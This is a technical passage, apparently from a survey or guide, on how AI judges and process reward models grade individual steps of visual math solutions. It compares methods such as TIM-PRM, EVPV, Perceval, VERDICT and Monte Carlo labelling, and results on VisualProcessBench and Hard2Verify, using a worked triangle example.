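The test is easy to adapt to steps. A user can have the judge grade a few dozen correct solutions twice, once with the right image and once with an image from another problem. The verdicts should change on steps that describe the image and stay the same on steps that only calculate. If they hardly change anywhere, the judge is relying on the text rather than the image.

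### Asking about the image before comparing the claim

Kuang and colleagues try to stop the solution's text from influencing how the judge reads the image. Their verifier, TIM-PRM, handles each step as follows:

1. It writes a short plan saying what it needs to check.
2. If the check depends on the image, it sends an open question to a second model, which sees the image but not the solution.
3. It compares the answer with the claim in the step and explains the result.
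4. It labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

In the triangle problem, a judge that asks "Is angle A 40°?" suggests the answer. TIM-PRM would ask something like "What values are marked at A and B?" If the second model answers "50° and 60°", the 40° in step 2 does not match and the verifier marks the step wrong. The verifier still has to catch the faulty subtraction in step 4 itself. An open question removes the influence of the step's text, but the second model can still misread the image. If it also reads the angle as 40°, step 2 passes.

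The measured gain from training depends strongly on the verifier's size. On VisualProcessBench, training raised macro F1 from 51.1 to 60.3 for the 2B version, but only from 61.1 to 61.7 for the 8B version, a difference too small to mean much. Both versions improved more at finding the first wrong step, where F1 rose from 6.0 to 23.4 at 2B and from 17.2 to 26.4 at 8B, although even the higher scores are low.

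Little of the small verifier's gain comes from the second model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, being larger and better at reading images. The 2B verifier still scored 58.6 when a 2B model answered the questions instead, and it scored 60.7 with an 8B model, slightly more than with the 30B model.

Training is a more serious alternative explanation. Kuang and colleagues gave flawed solutions ten times the normal weight in training to stop the verifier from approving everything. Without the extra weight, the 2B verifier scored 56.7 instead of 60.3. They did not test a version that asked leading questions or no questions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the open questions.

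The 8B verifier asked a question on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of wrong ones. Kuang and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that it asks when a step requires reading the image, whether or not the step is right. But it judged about four in five wrong steps without asking a new question. Some of these steps contained errors in calculation or knowledge, and for others the verifier could reuse an earlier answer. Still, *Grounding the Score* finds that a large part of the errors in VisualProcessBench come from misreading the image, so a verifier that asked more often might catch more of these misreadings.

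Judging a nine-step solution this way takes about two extra questions, plus a written plan and analysis for every step, which is far more than a scoring model needs.

### Checking visual claims against a list of facts

*Grounding the Score* proposes explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), which reads the image only once per problem. The solver writes down the visual fact that each step depends on, if any. A separate 7B model, the extractor, sees the image and the question but not the solution. It lists measurements, relations such as "parallel", and the parts of the figure, with a confidence for each. A program then compares the solver's facts with the extractor's list.

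Each of the M visual claims in a solution gets a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1. A claim that matches an extracted fact gets that fact's confidence, and a clear claim without a match gets 0. The program combines the scores into a reliability r for the whole solution and turns r into a discount factor α:

r = exp[(1/M) Σ log(pⱼ + 0.000001)]

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

It then multiplies the judge's score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by α for every step that depends on the image, and leaves the other steps' scores unchanged.

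In the triangle problem, suppose the extractor reads angle A as 50° and angle B as 60°, with a confidence of 0.95 for each. The solver's claim about B gets a support score of 0.95. Its claim that A is 40° gets 0, because it is off by 25% and the program allows differences of up to 15% of the claimed value. This gives r ≈ 0.001 and α ≈ 0.007, and the score of step 2 shrinks almost to zero. If the solver had read A as 45°, the difference would have been only 11% and the program would have accepted the claim. The 15% tolerance suits measurements estimated from a graph but is too loose for printed numbers.

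The discount cannot change a verdict, because it multiplies a step's score by a positive number and a step counts as correct if its score is above zero. Yet every judge in the 2026 retest on VisualProcessBench scored 0.7 to 6.9 points higher with EVPV. The gains must therefore come from the extracted facts, which the judge also receives in its prompt.

The researchers' own 7B judge scored 67.5 with the extracted facts and 62.1 without them. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that they no longer described the figure properly, the score fell to 59.8, lower than with no facts at all. Wrong facts are a risk in practice because the extractor makes mistakes. Human annotators checked its lists for 534 problems and found that the image supported 82% of the listed facts, but only 74% of the relations. The lists contained 91.5% of the facts that the solutions needed.

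The discount can affect how several solutions are ranked, but it has two drawbacks when used this way. It pulls negative scores towards zero as well as positive ones, so a misread step that the judge had rightly given −1 ends up near neutral. It is also very sensitive to gaps in the extractor's list. If a correct solution makes five visual claims and the list contains each needed fact with an independent probability of 91.5%, there is a 36% chance that at least one claim has no support. When one of the five claims is unsupported and the other four each get 0.95, the scores of all image-dependent steps fall to about 1% of their value.

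The discount seems to make little difference even to rankings. When the 7B judge chose among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B, average accuracy over the benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 41.7%. Choosing by the number of steps with positive scores, which the discount cannot affect, raised it to 41.0%. With the 26B and 38B solvers, the full method beat this count by about one percentage point.

EVPV needs one extraction per problem, however many solutions the judge grades. For eight solutions of nine steps each, TIM-PRM would generate about 15 questions. But EVPV relies on the solver to indicate which steps use the image. InternVL2.5-8B failed to do so for 10.6% of the steps that needed it, and the 38B model for 1.2%. Solutions written before the grader chose EVPV usually don't include this information.

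Since the benefit comes mainly from the facts, a user can leave out the solver's list and the discount. In one call, a model lists what the image shows, given only the image and the question. The user then adds this list to the judge's prompt with the solution. In the triangle problem, the prompt would contain "angle A = 50°" from the list and "angle A = 40°" from the solver, so the judge could find the contradiction by reading text. The gain varies between judges, and testing the judge with and without the list on labelled solutions would show whether it helps.

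### Training a critic on perception alone

Perceval, the critic in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, looks only for false claims about the image. Most of its training questions require finding particular objects in large images, and a small share come from mathematics and general subjects. Qwen2.5-VL models answered each question three times, and a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the false visual claims in their answers. The 3B and 7B critics then learned to quote each marked claim word for word, so they may also have learned some of the stronger model's misreadings.

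The researchers used the critic mainly to train solvers. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this type, every token of a solution receives the same credit A, which is positive if the solution did better than others for the same question and negative if it did worse. With Perceval, the tokens of a false visual claim receive

A − α|A|

instead, where α is a penalty between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in EVPV). If A is 1 and α is 0.5, a false claim gets 0.5 and the rest of the solution gets 1. If A is −1, the false claim gets −1.5.

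A 3B solver trained with the critic scored about four points higher on finding objects in images than one trained with the same reinforcement learning but no critic. It gained about three points on mathematics and charts, and one on other tests of perception. The researchers switched the critic off for the mathematical training questions, so better reading of images seems to have carried over to problems where the solver also has to calculate.

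The formula only partly deals with solutions that misread the image and still reach the right answer. The triangle solution ends in the right answer, 70°, so its A would normally be positive. The misread angle would then get less credit than the other steps, but never less than zero. Training would still reinforce the misreading slightly for any α below 1.

Perceval can also correct a solution as the solver writes it. The program deletes everything from the first false claim onward and has the solver continue from there, sometimes with a hint about what was wrong. In the triangle problem, the solver would keep step 1 and read the angles again. Each round requires one pass of the critic and a partial rewrite.

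The gains from training are only indirect evidence of how well Perceval judges steps. A critic that raises many false alarms could still improve a solver if it penalised false claims more often than true ones. Anyone using Perceval as a judge should first measure its recall and false alarm rate on labelled visual errors, and would need a separate judge to check the reasoning.

### Using disagreement between judges

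A single score can hide an objection that concerns only the image. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three judges, each of which scores every step from 0 to 1 without seeing the others' scores. The visual judge checks the step against the image, the logical judge checks whether it follows from the previous steps, and the contextual judge checks whether it stays relevant to the question. All three are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts.

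VERDICT then moves the scores towards each other. If judge i gave the raw score ŝᵢ, its adjusted score sᵢ is

sᵢ = (mᵢ + λᵢŝᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ),

where mᵢ is the average adjusted score of the other two judges. The weight λᵢ determines how far a judge keeps to its own score. It is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The three equations have exactly one solution, which a program can calculate directly. VERDICT accepts a step if the mean adjusted score is above 0.6 and the dispersion, the average distance from that mean, is below 0.1.

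Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with raw scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, where the logical judge gives the low score. They report adjusted scores of about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77, which match the solutions to the equations (0.804, 0.545 and 0.775) apart from rounding. They also state that the adjustment leaves the mean unchanged, but it rises from 0.700 to 0.708. The table shows this case and the two in which another judge gives the low score.

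| Judge that objects | Raw scores (visual, logical, contextual) | Adjusted scores | Mean, before and after | Dispersion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.80, 0.54, 0.77 | 0.700, 0.708 | 0.109 |
| Visual | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.48, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.700, 0.660 | 0.120 |
| Contextual | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.58 | 0.700, 0.733 | 0.100 |

The equations preserve the λ-weighted sum of the scores, as the paper's supplement correctly says. In the published example, this sum is 1.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.37 both before and after the adjustment. The ordinary mean is guaranteed to stay the same only if all three weights are equal.

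The error does not change the decision in the example, since VERDICT rejects the step either way. It matters more when the visual judge objects, because the mean then falls by 0.04. According to the supplement, the shift stayed below 0.01 for all scores in the experiments. If that is right, the visual judge must rarely, if ever, have objected this strongly on its own, although one would hope for a lone visual objection when a solver misreads an image.

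In the triangle problem, the visual judge might give step 2 a score of 0.1 while the other two give it 0.9 because the step is clear and relevant. The adjusted scores would have a mean of 0.58 and a dispersion of 0.16, so VERDICT would reject the step on both counts. When the other two judges give 0.9, the visual judge must score a step below 0.4 to block it. If it misreads the angle or follows the text, it will not mark the step down. This is a real danger because the visual judge is the same model that failed in 30.5% of Park and colleagues' comparisons.

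Sinha and colleagues tested using VERDICT to build solutions. The solver proposed three versions of each step, and VERDICT picked one. This raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%. Picking the version with the highest average raw score from the same three judges gave 68.7%, so most of the gain came from having several versions and three judges to score them. The adjustment and the acceptance rule together added the remaining 1.5 points.

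The researchers also applied the acceptance rule to unadjusted scores, and accuracy fell by two to three points. This comparison may be unfair to the unadjusted scores. In the published example, the dispersion is 0.267 before the adjustment and 0.109 after it. If the researchers kept the limit at 0.1, the rule was much stricter for unadjusted scores, and a fair test would have used a higher limit.

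Disagreement is a fairly weak sign of error. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, 52% of the rejected steps belonged to solutions with a wrong final answer, compared with 38% of the accepted steps. Steps with high dispersion can also be correct. These figures are based on final answers rather than step labels, so they do not measure VERDICT's recall on error steps.

When everything runs in sequence, VERDICT takes 3.8 times as long as the solver alone. Proposing three versions of each step takes 3.0 times the solver's time, and producing the nine scores takes the other 0.8. Someone who grades finished solutions needs only three scores per step, each a few tokens long. These scores are worth keeping separate, because a reviewer who sees a low visual score beside a high logical one knows to check the figure first.

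## Training an open-source model to judge steps

A user who has a judge's weights can also retrain it for grading, using solutions whose steps are already labelled. Most of the work is in producing the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Athena* that training a 7-billion-parameter judge took 12 hours on eight AMD processors, while labelling its 300,000 solutions took 20 days. The judge also learns any mistakes in the labels, and these vary with the labelling method.

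### Human labels, inserted errors and labels from a stronger model

Human labels are the most trustworthy, but training usually takes far more labels than testing. Labeling the two million steps in VisualPRM-8B's training data by hand would have taken about 2,900 working days and cost roughly $107,000 at the pace and pay of the VisualProcessBench annotators. Tired or hurried annotators also miss errors, and a judge trained on their labels learns to miss them too. The multimodal judges compared below were all trained on automatic labels.

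One automatic method is to insert errors on purpose. For part of ProJudge-173k, a training set for judges, Ai and colleagues took 8,000 science and mathematics problems with known solutions and had GPT-4o write several flawed versions of each solution, marking which steps it had made wrong and how. As in the test sets, these labels should be fairly accurate, but the errors may be unnatural. Experts rejected many inserted errors for *MMErroR*, which suggests that some insertions fail altogether. The filters for ProJudge-173k check for broken formats, contradictory labels and repetitive errors, so they would not catch a correct step that GPT-4o had marked as wrong.

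A stronger model can instead label solutions that other models wrote while trying to solve the problems. GPT-4o labelled the other 147,000 solutions in ProJudge-173k this way. The errors in these solutions are ones that models actually make, but the training set treats the labeller's own mistakes as correct labels. If GPT-4o overlooks the misread 40° in the triangle problem, the judge learns to approve a step that contradicts the figure.

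### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labels need only an answer key and a model that can continue a solution. The score of step i is

mcᵢ = (continuations from step i that reach the correct answer) / (continuations sampled).

The table applies Wang and colleagues' rule to the triangle problem. The rule labels a step correct if at least one of 16 continuations from it reaches the answer in the key, which is 70° here. The counts are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect.

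| Step | Continuations that reach 70° | Monte Carlo label | Judged with earlier steps taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the marked angles | 14 of 16 | correct | neutral |
| 2. A = 40°, B = 60° | 2 of 16 | correct | wrong |
| 3. C = 180° − 40° − 60° | 1 of 16 | correct | correct |
| 4. C = 70° | 16 of 16 | correct | wrong |

The score estimates a solver's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, so a false step can still score high. Step 2 passes because the solver looked at the figure again in two continuations and corrected the angle. The false subtraction in step 4 gets a perfect score because a continuation that starts from "C = 70°" only has to repeat the right answer. If the solver had subtracted correctly and written 80°, most or all of the continuations would have ended in a wrong answer, and the correct subtraction could easily have been labeled "wrong".

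The chance of reaching the right answer from a step also depends on which solver continues the solution, even though the step's correctness does not. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, the problem is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution so far has factorised 133 as 13 × 10. A weak solver continues with these factors and fails. A strong solver finds that they do not give whole numbers, tries 19 × 7 and reaches the right answer, so the false factorisation counts as correct.

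They compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels of Lightman and colleagues on 50 text problems, using eight continuations per step. The Monte Carlo labels were right on 78.2% of the steps when Mistral-7B continued the solutions and on 83.4% when Qwen2.5-72B did. Both figures are below the 88% that a program would score on the full set of human labels by calling every step correct, if both the good steps (76%) and the neutral ones (12%) counted as correct. Stronger solvers do not fix this. When a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continued the solutions, more than 98% of the steps were labelled correct, because such a model usually repairs the mistakes it inherits.

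A judge trained on a strong solver's continuations will also be too optimistic about a weak solver's solutions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a predicted score r into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here q₁ is the chance of success for the solver that produced the training labels, and q₂ is the chance for the solver whose work the judge scores. When the 2-billion-parameter model InternVL2.5-2B continued the solutions, a judge built on InternVL3-8B overestimated the chance of success on average. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, a set of problems outside the judge's training data.

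Their remedy, BayesianPRM, combines the predictions of several scoring models. A network trained on held-out Monte Carlo results estimates which models should be most reliable for the solution at hand, and those models get more weight. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the model's prediction and β sets the degree of caution, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted models predict 0.9 and 0.5 and β is 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.62. If both predict 0.7, it stays at 0.7, so the correction lowers the score only where the models disagree. This should give better estimates of a weak solver's chances, but it doesn't help the judge decide whether a step is true.

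### VisualPRM's training

Wang and colleagues built VisualPRM-8B's training set, VisualPRM400K, from Monte Carlo labels alone. InternVL2.5 models wrote four solutions to each question, and the researchers merged steps when a solution had more than 12. The set contains about 400,000 solutions and two million steps, and labeling them required about 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps are labeled wrong.

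The training takes the form of a chat. The first turn contains the image, the question and step 1, each later turn adds one step, and the model must answer every turn with a plus or a minus. This format lets a program score a finished solution in one pass. All the steps are already written, and the model's prediction at any point depends only on the text before it, so the program can fill in a plus sign after every step beforehand and read all the scores at once.

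When the model scores step 5, its input has a plus sign after each of the first four steps, including any that it would have rejected. These plus signs could make it more lenient towards steps that build on an earlier mistake.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version to say whether a step raises or lowers the chance of success compared with the step before. It scored 55.0 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.0 for the other version, even though its task seems closer to judging the step itself. They attribute the lower score to noise in the labels, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. If the true chance of success stays at 50% from one step to the next, two counts of successes out of 16 will be equal only 14% of the time, so most labels would show a rise or fall when the true chance had not changed.

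Requiring more than one success before labeling a step correct lowered VisualPRM's score, and Li and colleagues found the same in 2026. Their judge, built on InternVL2.5-8B, scored 65.1 when a step needed one success in 16 attempts, 64.3 when it needed two and 63.0 when it needed three. A stricter rule rejects some wrong steps from which the solver reached the right answer by luck, but it also rejects sound steps in hard problems. If a solver can correctly complete a sound opening one time in ten, the opening is labeled wrong 19% of the time when it needs one success, 51% when it needs two and 79% when it needs three.

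### Sound steps with low scores

Kuang and colleagues classified 57 steps that VisualPRM-8B misjudged. The model approved 20 steps that misread the image and eight that relied on false knowledge, and it gave low scores to 19 sound first steps and six sound last steps. The remaining four failures did not fit any category. Kuang and colleagues think that the Monte Carlo labels the model was trained on probably caused the low scores for first and last steps.

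In one VisualPRM400K example, a harmless opening line was nearly labelled an error. The question asks for the date in a letter, and the line only announces that the steps will follow. Only one of 16 continuations from it reached the right answer. If the line's true success rate was 1 in 16, a second set of 16 continuations would have a 36% chance of containing no right answer, and the line would then be labelled an error. A judge trained on many such mistaken labels can learn to distrust the opening of any problem that looks difficult.

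The last line of that example gives the final answer as 11/20 and scores zero, although nine of the 16 continuations from the previous step succeeded. Once a solution has stated its answer, the continuations nearly always succeed or fail together because the answer is already fixed. If the date is in another form in the answer key and the checking program does not recognise the match, a correct last line is marked as an error.

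Last steps could also get low scores even when the checking is faultless. In a solution with a wrong final answer, the last step is almost certain to be labelled "wrong", while earlier steps often avoid that label because some continuation from them still reaches the right answer. The judge may therefore learn to give last steps low scores in general. Anyone training on Monte Carlo labels can check for both biases by comparing the judge's false alarm rates on first, middle and last steps.

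### Selecting better Monte Carlo labels

Because the labels depend on the solver, Wang, Liu and colleagues have both a weak and a strong solver continue each solution, and keep only the steps on which the two labels agree. A step is probably sound if even the weak solver can reach the answer from it, and probably wrong if even the strong one never does. In the test on 50 problems, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 83.4% to 94.1%. Agreement between two strong solvers gave only 85.6%, presumably because both reach the right answer despite the same faulty steps. Part of the gain could come from dropping steps that are harder to judge.

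The judge Athena-PRM started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learned to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, using about 600,000 questions and labels that a program can produce from the answer key. It then learned to judge steps from only 5,000 solutions, and the training gave double weight to solutions containing a wrong step.

Athena-PRM scored 65.9 on VisualProcessBench, 3.9 points above VisualPRM-8B. Its whole lead comes from three of the benchmark's five question sources, including MMMU, where it scored 74.1 and VisualPRM-8B scored 58.5. On the other two, MathVision and MathVerse, which supply 61% of the solutions, Athena-PRM scored slightly lower than VisualPRM-8B. These results give no reason to prefer Athena-PRM for grading problems like those in MathVision and MathVerse.

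Li and colleagues left the labels alone and selected among the solutions. They worked with a later version of VisualPRM400K that has 565,000 solutions, of which only 7.7% contain both steps labelled correct and steps labelled wrong. Their Balanced-Information Score ranks a solution by

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R,

where p is the share of its steps labelled correct and R is the average Monte Carlo score of those steps. A solution with half its steps labelled correct and an average score of 0.8 gets 0.24. If all the steps are labelled correct, with an average of 0.9, the result is only 0.045, because the judge sees no contrast. If half are labelled correct but their average is 2 in 16, it is 0.0375, because those labels are probably lucky rescues.

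The judge built on InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.5 when trained on the best-ranked tenth of the solutions, compared with 65.1 when trained on all of them and 62.9 on a random tenth. A judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed the best quarter to match its full-data score of 65.6. Much of the labelling in the original set, which took 32 million continuations, was probably unnecessary. However, the ranking requires Monte Carlo scores, so it saves training time but not labelling time.

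In the same experiments, the Qwen judge scored 62.0 when trained on a random 10% of the data but 59.8 when trained on a random 15%. A two-point gap between judges that were each trained only once may therefore be due to chance.

### Learning from a stronger model's verdicts

Ai and colleagues train the model on ProJudge-173k in two ways, alternating between them at random. In the direct version, the model sees the problem, the correct final answer and a student's solution, and gives a label, error type and explanation for each step. In the other version, it first writes its own solution that reaches the given answer, then uses that solution to grade the student's steps. The training rewards it for both the solution and the grades. The idea is that working through a problem first makes it easier to notice where a student goes wrong.

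With alternating training, the step accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B on ProJudgeBench rose from 25.6% to 84.5%. Ordinary training reached 83.4%, so solving the problem first added about one point. On questions from OlympicArena, a source of competition problems that the training set leaves out, it added 3.4 points for InternVL2.5-8B but only 0.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Much of the 59-point rise could come from learning the output format. If the untrained model's low score came from unreadable output, the model could have gained 53 points without getting better at finding errors, because marking every step correct scores 78.4%. Only the last six points, from 78.4% to 84.5%, clearly require judgement.

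The scores for naming error types better reflect what the model learned about errors. They rose from 6.8% to 45.4%, which a model could not achieve by marking every step as correct in the right format. Even the estimate of 21% for the untrained model's readable verdicts is less than half the trained model's score. Assuming again that these scores are shares of all error steps, the trained judge catches at least 45% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of at least 5%. Training a second copy on the same solutions with every step labelled correct would separate format from judgement more cleanly, since that copy's score would be the contribution of the format.

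Because GPT-4o labelled the training data, the model was trained to agree with GPT-4o. Its scores were very close to GPT-4o's, at 84.5% against 85.1% for step accuracy and 45.4% against 44.9% for error types. More training on the same labels would mainly make it match GPT-4o more closely, including where GPT-4o is wrong.

The student model named 31.0% of visual interpretation errors and GPT-4o only 9.6%, although one would expect the student to inherit its teacher's weakness at catching misread images. GPT-4o did better on numerical errors, naming 40.9% against the student's 22.1%. The student may use the label "visual interpretation" more readily than GPT-4o does. Ai and colleagues also removed training examples with repetitive errors, which may have left a larger share of visual errors.

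In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write solutions that first describe the image and then reason about it, and OpenAI's o4-mini to judge each step up to the first error. The resulting dataset has about 290,000 solutions, more than two thirds of them to abstract puzzles. o4-mini labelled 17% of the steps as wrong, and 86% of the errors it found were in the description of the image.

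Monte Carlo labels agreed with o4-mini's on only about 20% of the flawed solutions. Judges trained on o4-mini's labels were better at choosing among solutions, but Ong and colleagues did not compare either set of labels with human ones, so it is unclear how often o4-mini was right.

The judges learned to check image descriptions only when their training data included labels for them. Ong and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 true descriptions and 1,000 with one small inserted error. Judges trained without these labels had an F1 score of 33.3, the same macro F1 as a judge that approves everything. With the labels, the 3B judge reached 66.8 and the 7B judge 70.3. The untrained models had scored 46.8 and 56.3, so training on the reasoning steps alone had made them worse at checking image descriptions.

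### Trained judges and proprietary models

The table compares the trained judges with two proprietary models on VisualProcessBench. TIM-PRM, the verifier that generates open-ended questions about the image, was trained on solutions for which Monte Carlo labels matched the judgments of a larger Qwen model.

| Judge | Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B | Monte Carlo | 400,000 | 62.0 |
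| InternVL2.5-8B, trained by Li and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 565,000 | 65.1 |
| the same, with the best tenth of the data | Monte Carlo | 56,000 | 65.5 |
| Athena-PRM (7B) | Monte Carlo, two solvers agreeing | 5,000 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-3B | o4-mini | 290,000 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | o4-mini | 290,000 | 58.6 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | Monte Carlo and Qwen3-VL-30B agreeing | 13,000 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | no special training | – | 60.3 |
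| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no special training | – | 62.3 |

The ranking in the table is uncertain because the papers used different procedures. Li and colleagues, for example, measured the untrained InternVL2.5-8B at 52.3, against 48.0 in the original test. The 3B judge also scored higher than the 7B version, which is odd enough that the training should be repeated before anyone concludes that smaller is better. Still, judges of 3 to 8 billion parameters clearly reached the level of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen-VL-PRM-3B did so with hardly any advanced mathematics in its training data, although most of the test is mathematical.

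Small trained judges therefore match the proprietary models of 2024. The papers repeat proprietary scores from March 2025, and several generations of proprietary models have come out since. The evidence is mixed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. In the 2026 retest, the trained 7B judge from *Grounding the Score* scored five points below Gemini without the lists of extracted facts and one point below with them. None of these results covers a proprietary model from 2026, so it is unsafe to assume that a trained 7B or 8B judge matches one.

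Open-source models have improved too, which makes the benefit of training harder to predict. In Li and colleagues' tests, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 49.7 to 65.6. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 61.1 without such training and gained only 0.6 points from TIM-PRM's training, though that used a different method and far less data. Anyone planning to train a judge should first test a current model of the same size on their own labelled solutions. If it already catches most of the errors they care about, the money may be better spent on more human labels for testing it.

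## Grading steps that are hard to check

Even a well-trained judge cannot grade some steps reliably. A step is hard to check if the judge could not solve the problem itself, there is no reference answer, the solution is very long, or experts would disagree about the step. The triangle problem has none of these difficulties, but olympiad proofs and research papers usually have several. Most of the recent evidence comes from olympiad proofs, and nearly all of it is text-only.

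### Problems the judge cannot solve

On ProJudgeBench, Ai and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0's step accuracy fell from 80.2% on high-school problems to 56.2% on problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems in mathematics and physics. Solution length is unlikely to explain the drop, because solutions to competition problems average 21 steps, about the same as solutions to school problems. A higher share of errors cannot explain it either, because about 20% of steps are wrong in competition mathematics and 23% in competition physics, so a judge that approved every step would score between 77% and 80%. If the OlympiadBench solutions have similar error rates, Gemini must have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct steps or given no readable verdict on them, even if it missed every error.

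The subjects explain part of the drop, because OlympiadBench has no biology or chemistry problems, and most judges were more accurate on those. Problems that are easy for people are not always easy for a judge. Judges were not consistently most accurate on primary-school problems, and Ai and colleagues attribute this to the varied and loosely structured reasoning in those problems.

*MMErroR* gives more direct evidence that judging and solving are correlated. The table shows how often five models answered the original questions correctly, with 200 questions in each group. The last two columns reverse the comparison, combining these results with each model's overall score to estimate how often it names the error type on questions it can and cannot answer.

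| Model | Answers correctly, error type named | Answers correctly, error type misnamed | Names error type, can answer | Names error type, cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 71.5% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 85.5% | 74.5% | 70% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 85.0% | 72.0% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 80.5% | 71.0% | 46% | 34% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 75.0% | 72.5% | 40% | 37% |

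On questions it cannot answer, GPT-5.2 identifies the error type correctly about as often as a judge that always picks the most common type (44%). The difference for LLaMA-4-Maverick is small enough to be due to chance.

This is a correlation, so being able to solve a problem may not be what helps the judge diagnose the error. A blurred diagram or an obscure topic could make both solving and diagnosing harder. The two groups of questions may also contain different mixes of error types, which would affect the results because a model that often answers "misapplied knowledge" will be right mostly on questions with that error. A better test would show the judge a correct worked solution for a random half of the questions and measure whether its diagnoses are more accurate on that half.

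A model that can solve hard problems may still be unreliable at grading solutions to them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs.

### Hard2Verify

The Hard2Verify benchmark (Pandit et al., October 2025) is the closest test of step-level judging on problems at the limit of what models could then solve. It is text-only because the researchers removed every problem that depended on an image. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the IMO and the Putnam, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, which have no short final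 answer to compare.

Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step, compared with about 40 seconds for VisualProcessBench. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, a figure that includes any step derived from an earlier mistake.

The main score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and the share of correct steps that it approves. A coin flip scores 50, and a judge that approves everything scores zero. The paper also reports the ordinary average of the two rates, so readers can calculate both rates from the two averages, but not which rate is which. The table lists the higher one as the rate for correct steps, an assumption based on what the paper's description of the judges implies.

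| Judge | Access | Balanced F1 | Recall on error steps | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 85.8 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 83.1 | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | open-source | 74.6 | 62% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | open-source | 70.9 | 57% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | open-source | 64.0 | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 60.4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 24.7 | 14% | 2% |
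| Llama-3.3-70B | open-source | 18.4 | 10% | 2% |

Weak judges fail by approving nearly everything. They raise false alarms no more often than strong judges, but their recall falls from 79% to 10%. Of the 29 judges in the full test, 22 were open-source, and only two of those, the gpt-oss models, beat any of the five best proprietary judges. However, two other proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored below several open-source models.

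ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, an open-source judge, accepted too many flawed steps. It approved one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. A judge has to detect that part of the proof is missing in such steps, and redoing the arithmetic doesn't help because neither contains a false calculation.

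Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The model still located some errors on Hard2Verify, since a judge that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of nine steps at random would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues call the result worse than random guessing, but they put random guessing at 50, which is too high for this task because guessing the exact position of an error is much harder than guessing a label.

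Its training may explain part of the drop, because the chance of reaching the right final answer means little when the task is to write a proof. But another such model, UniversalPRM-7B, scored 60.3 at labelling every step, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

Judges graded these problems better when they reasoned for longer. Between low and high reasoning effort, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its low-effort score. Majority voting over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B barely helped.

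Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge needs time to work through the steps in order, and that combining many rushed judgements is no substitute. Another explanation is statistical. If each run has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority of nine independent runs will notice it about 10% of the time, so voting usually discards the few correct objections.

Strong judges were also better at finding the first error when they had to label every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked directly for the first error and 62.8 when it labeled every step and the first error was taken from those labels. GPT-5 improved from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6, so both prompts are worth trying.

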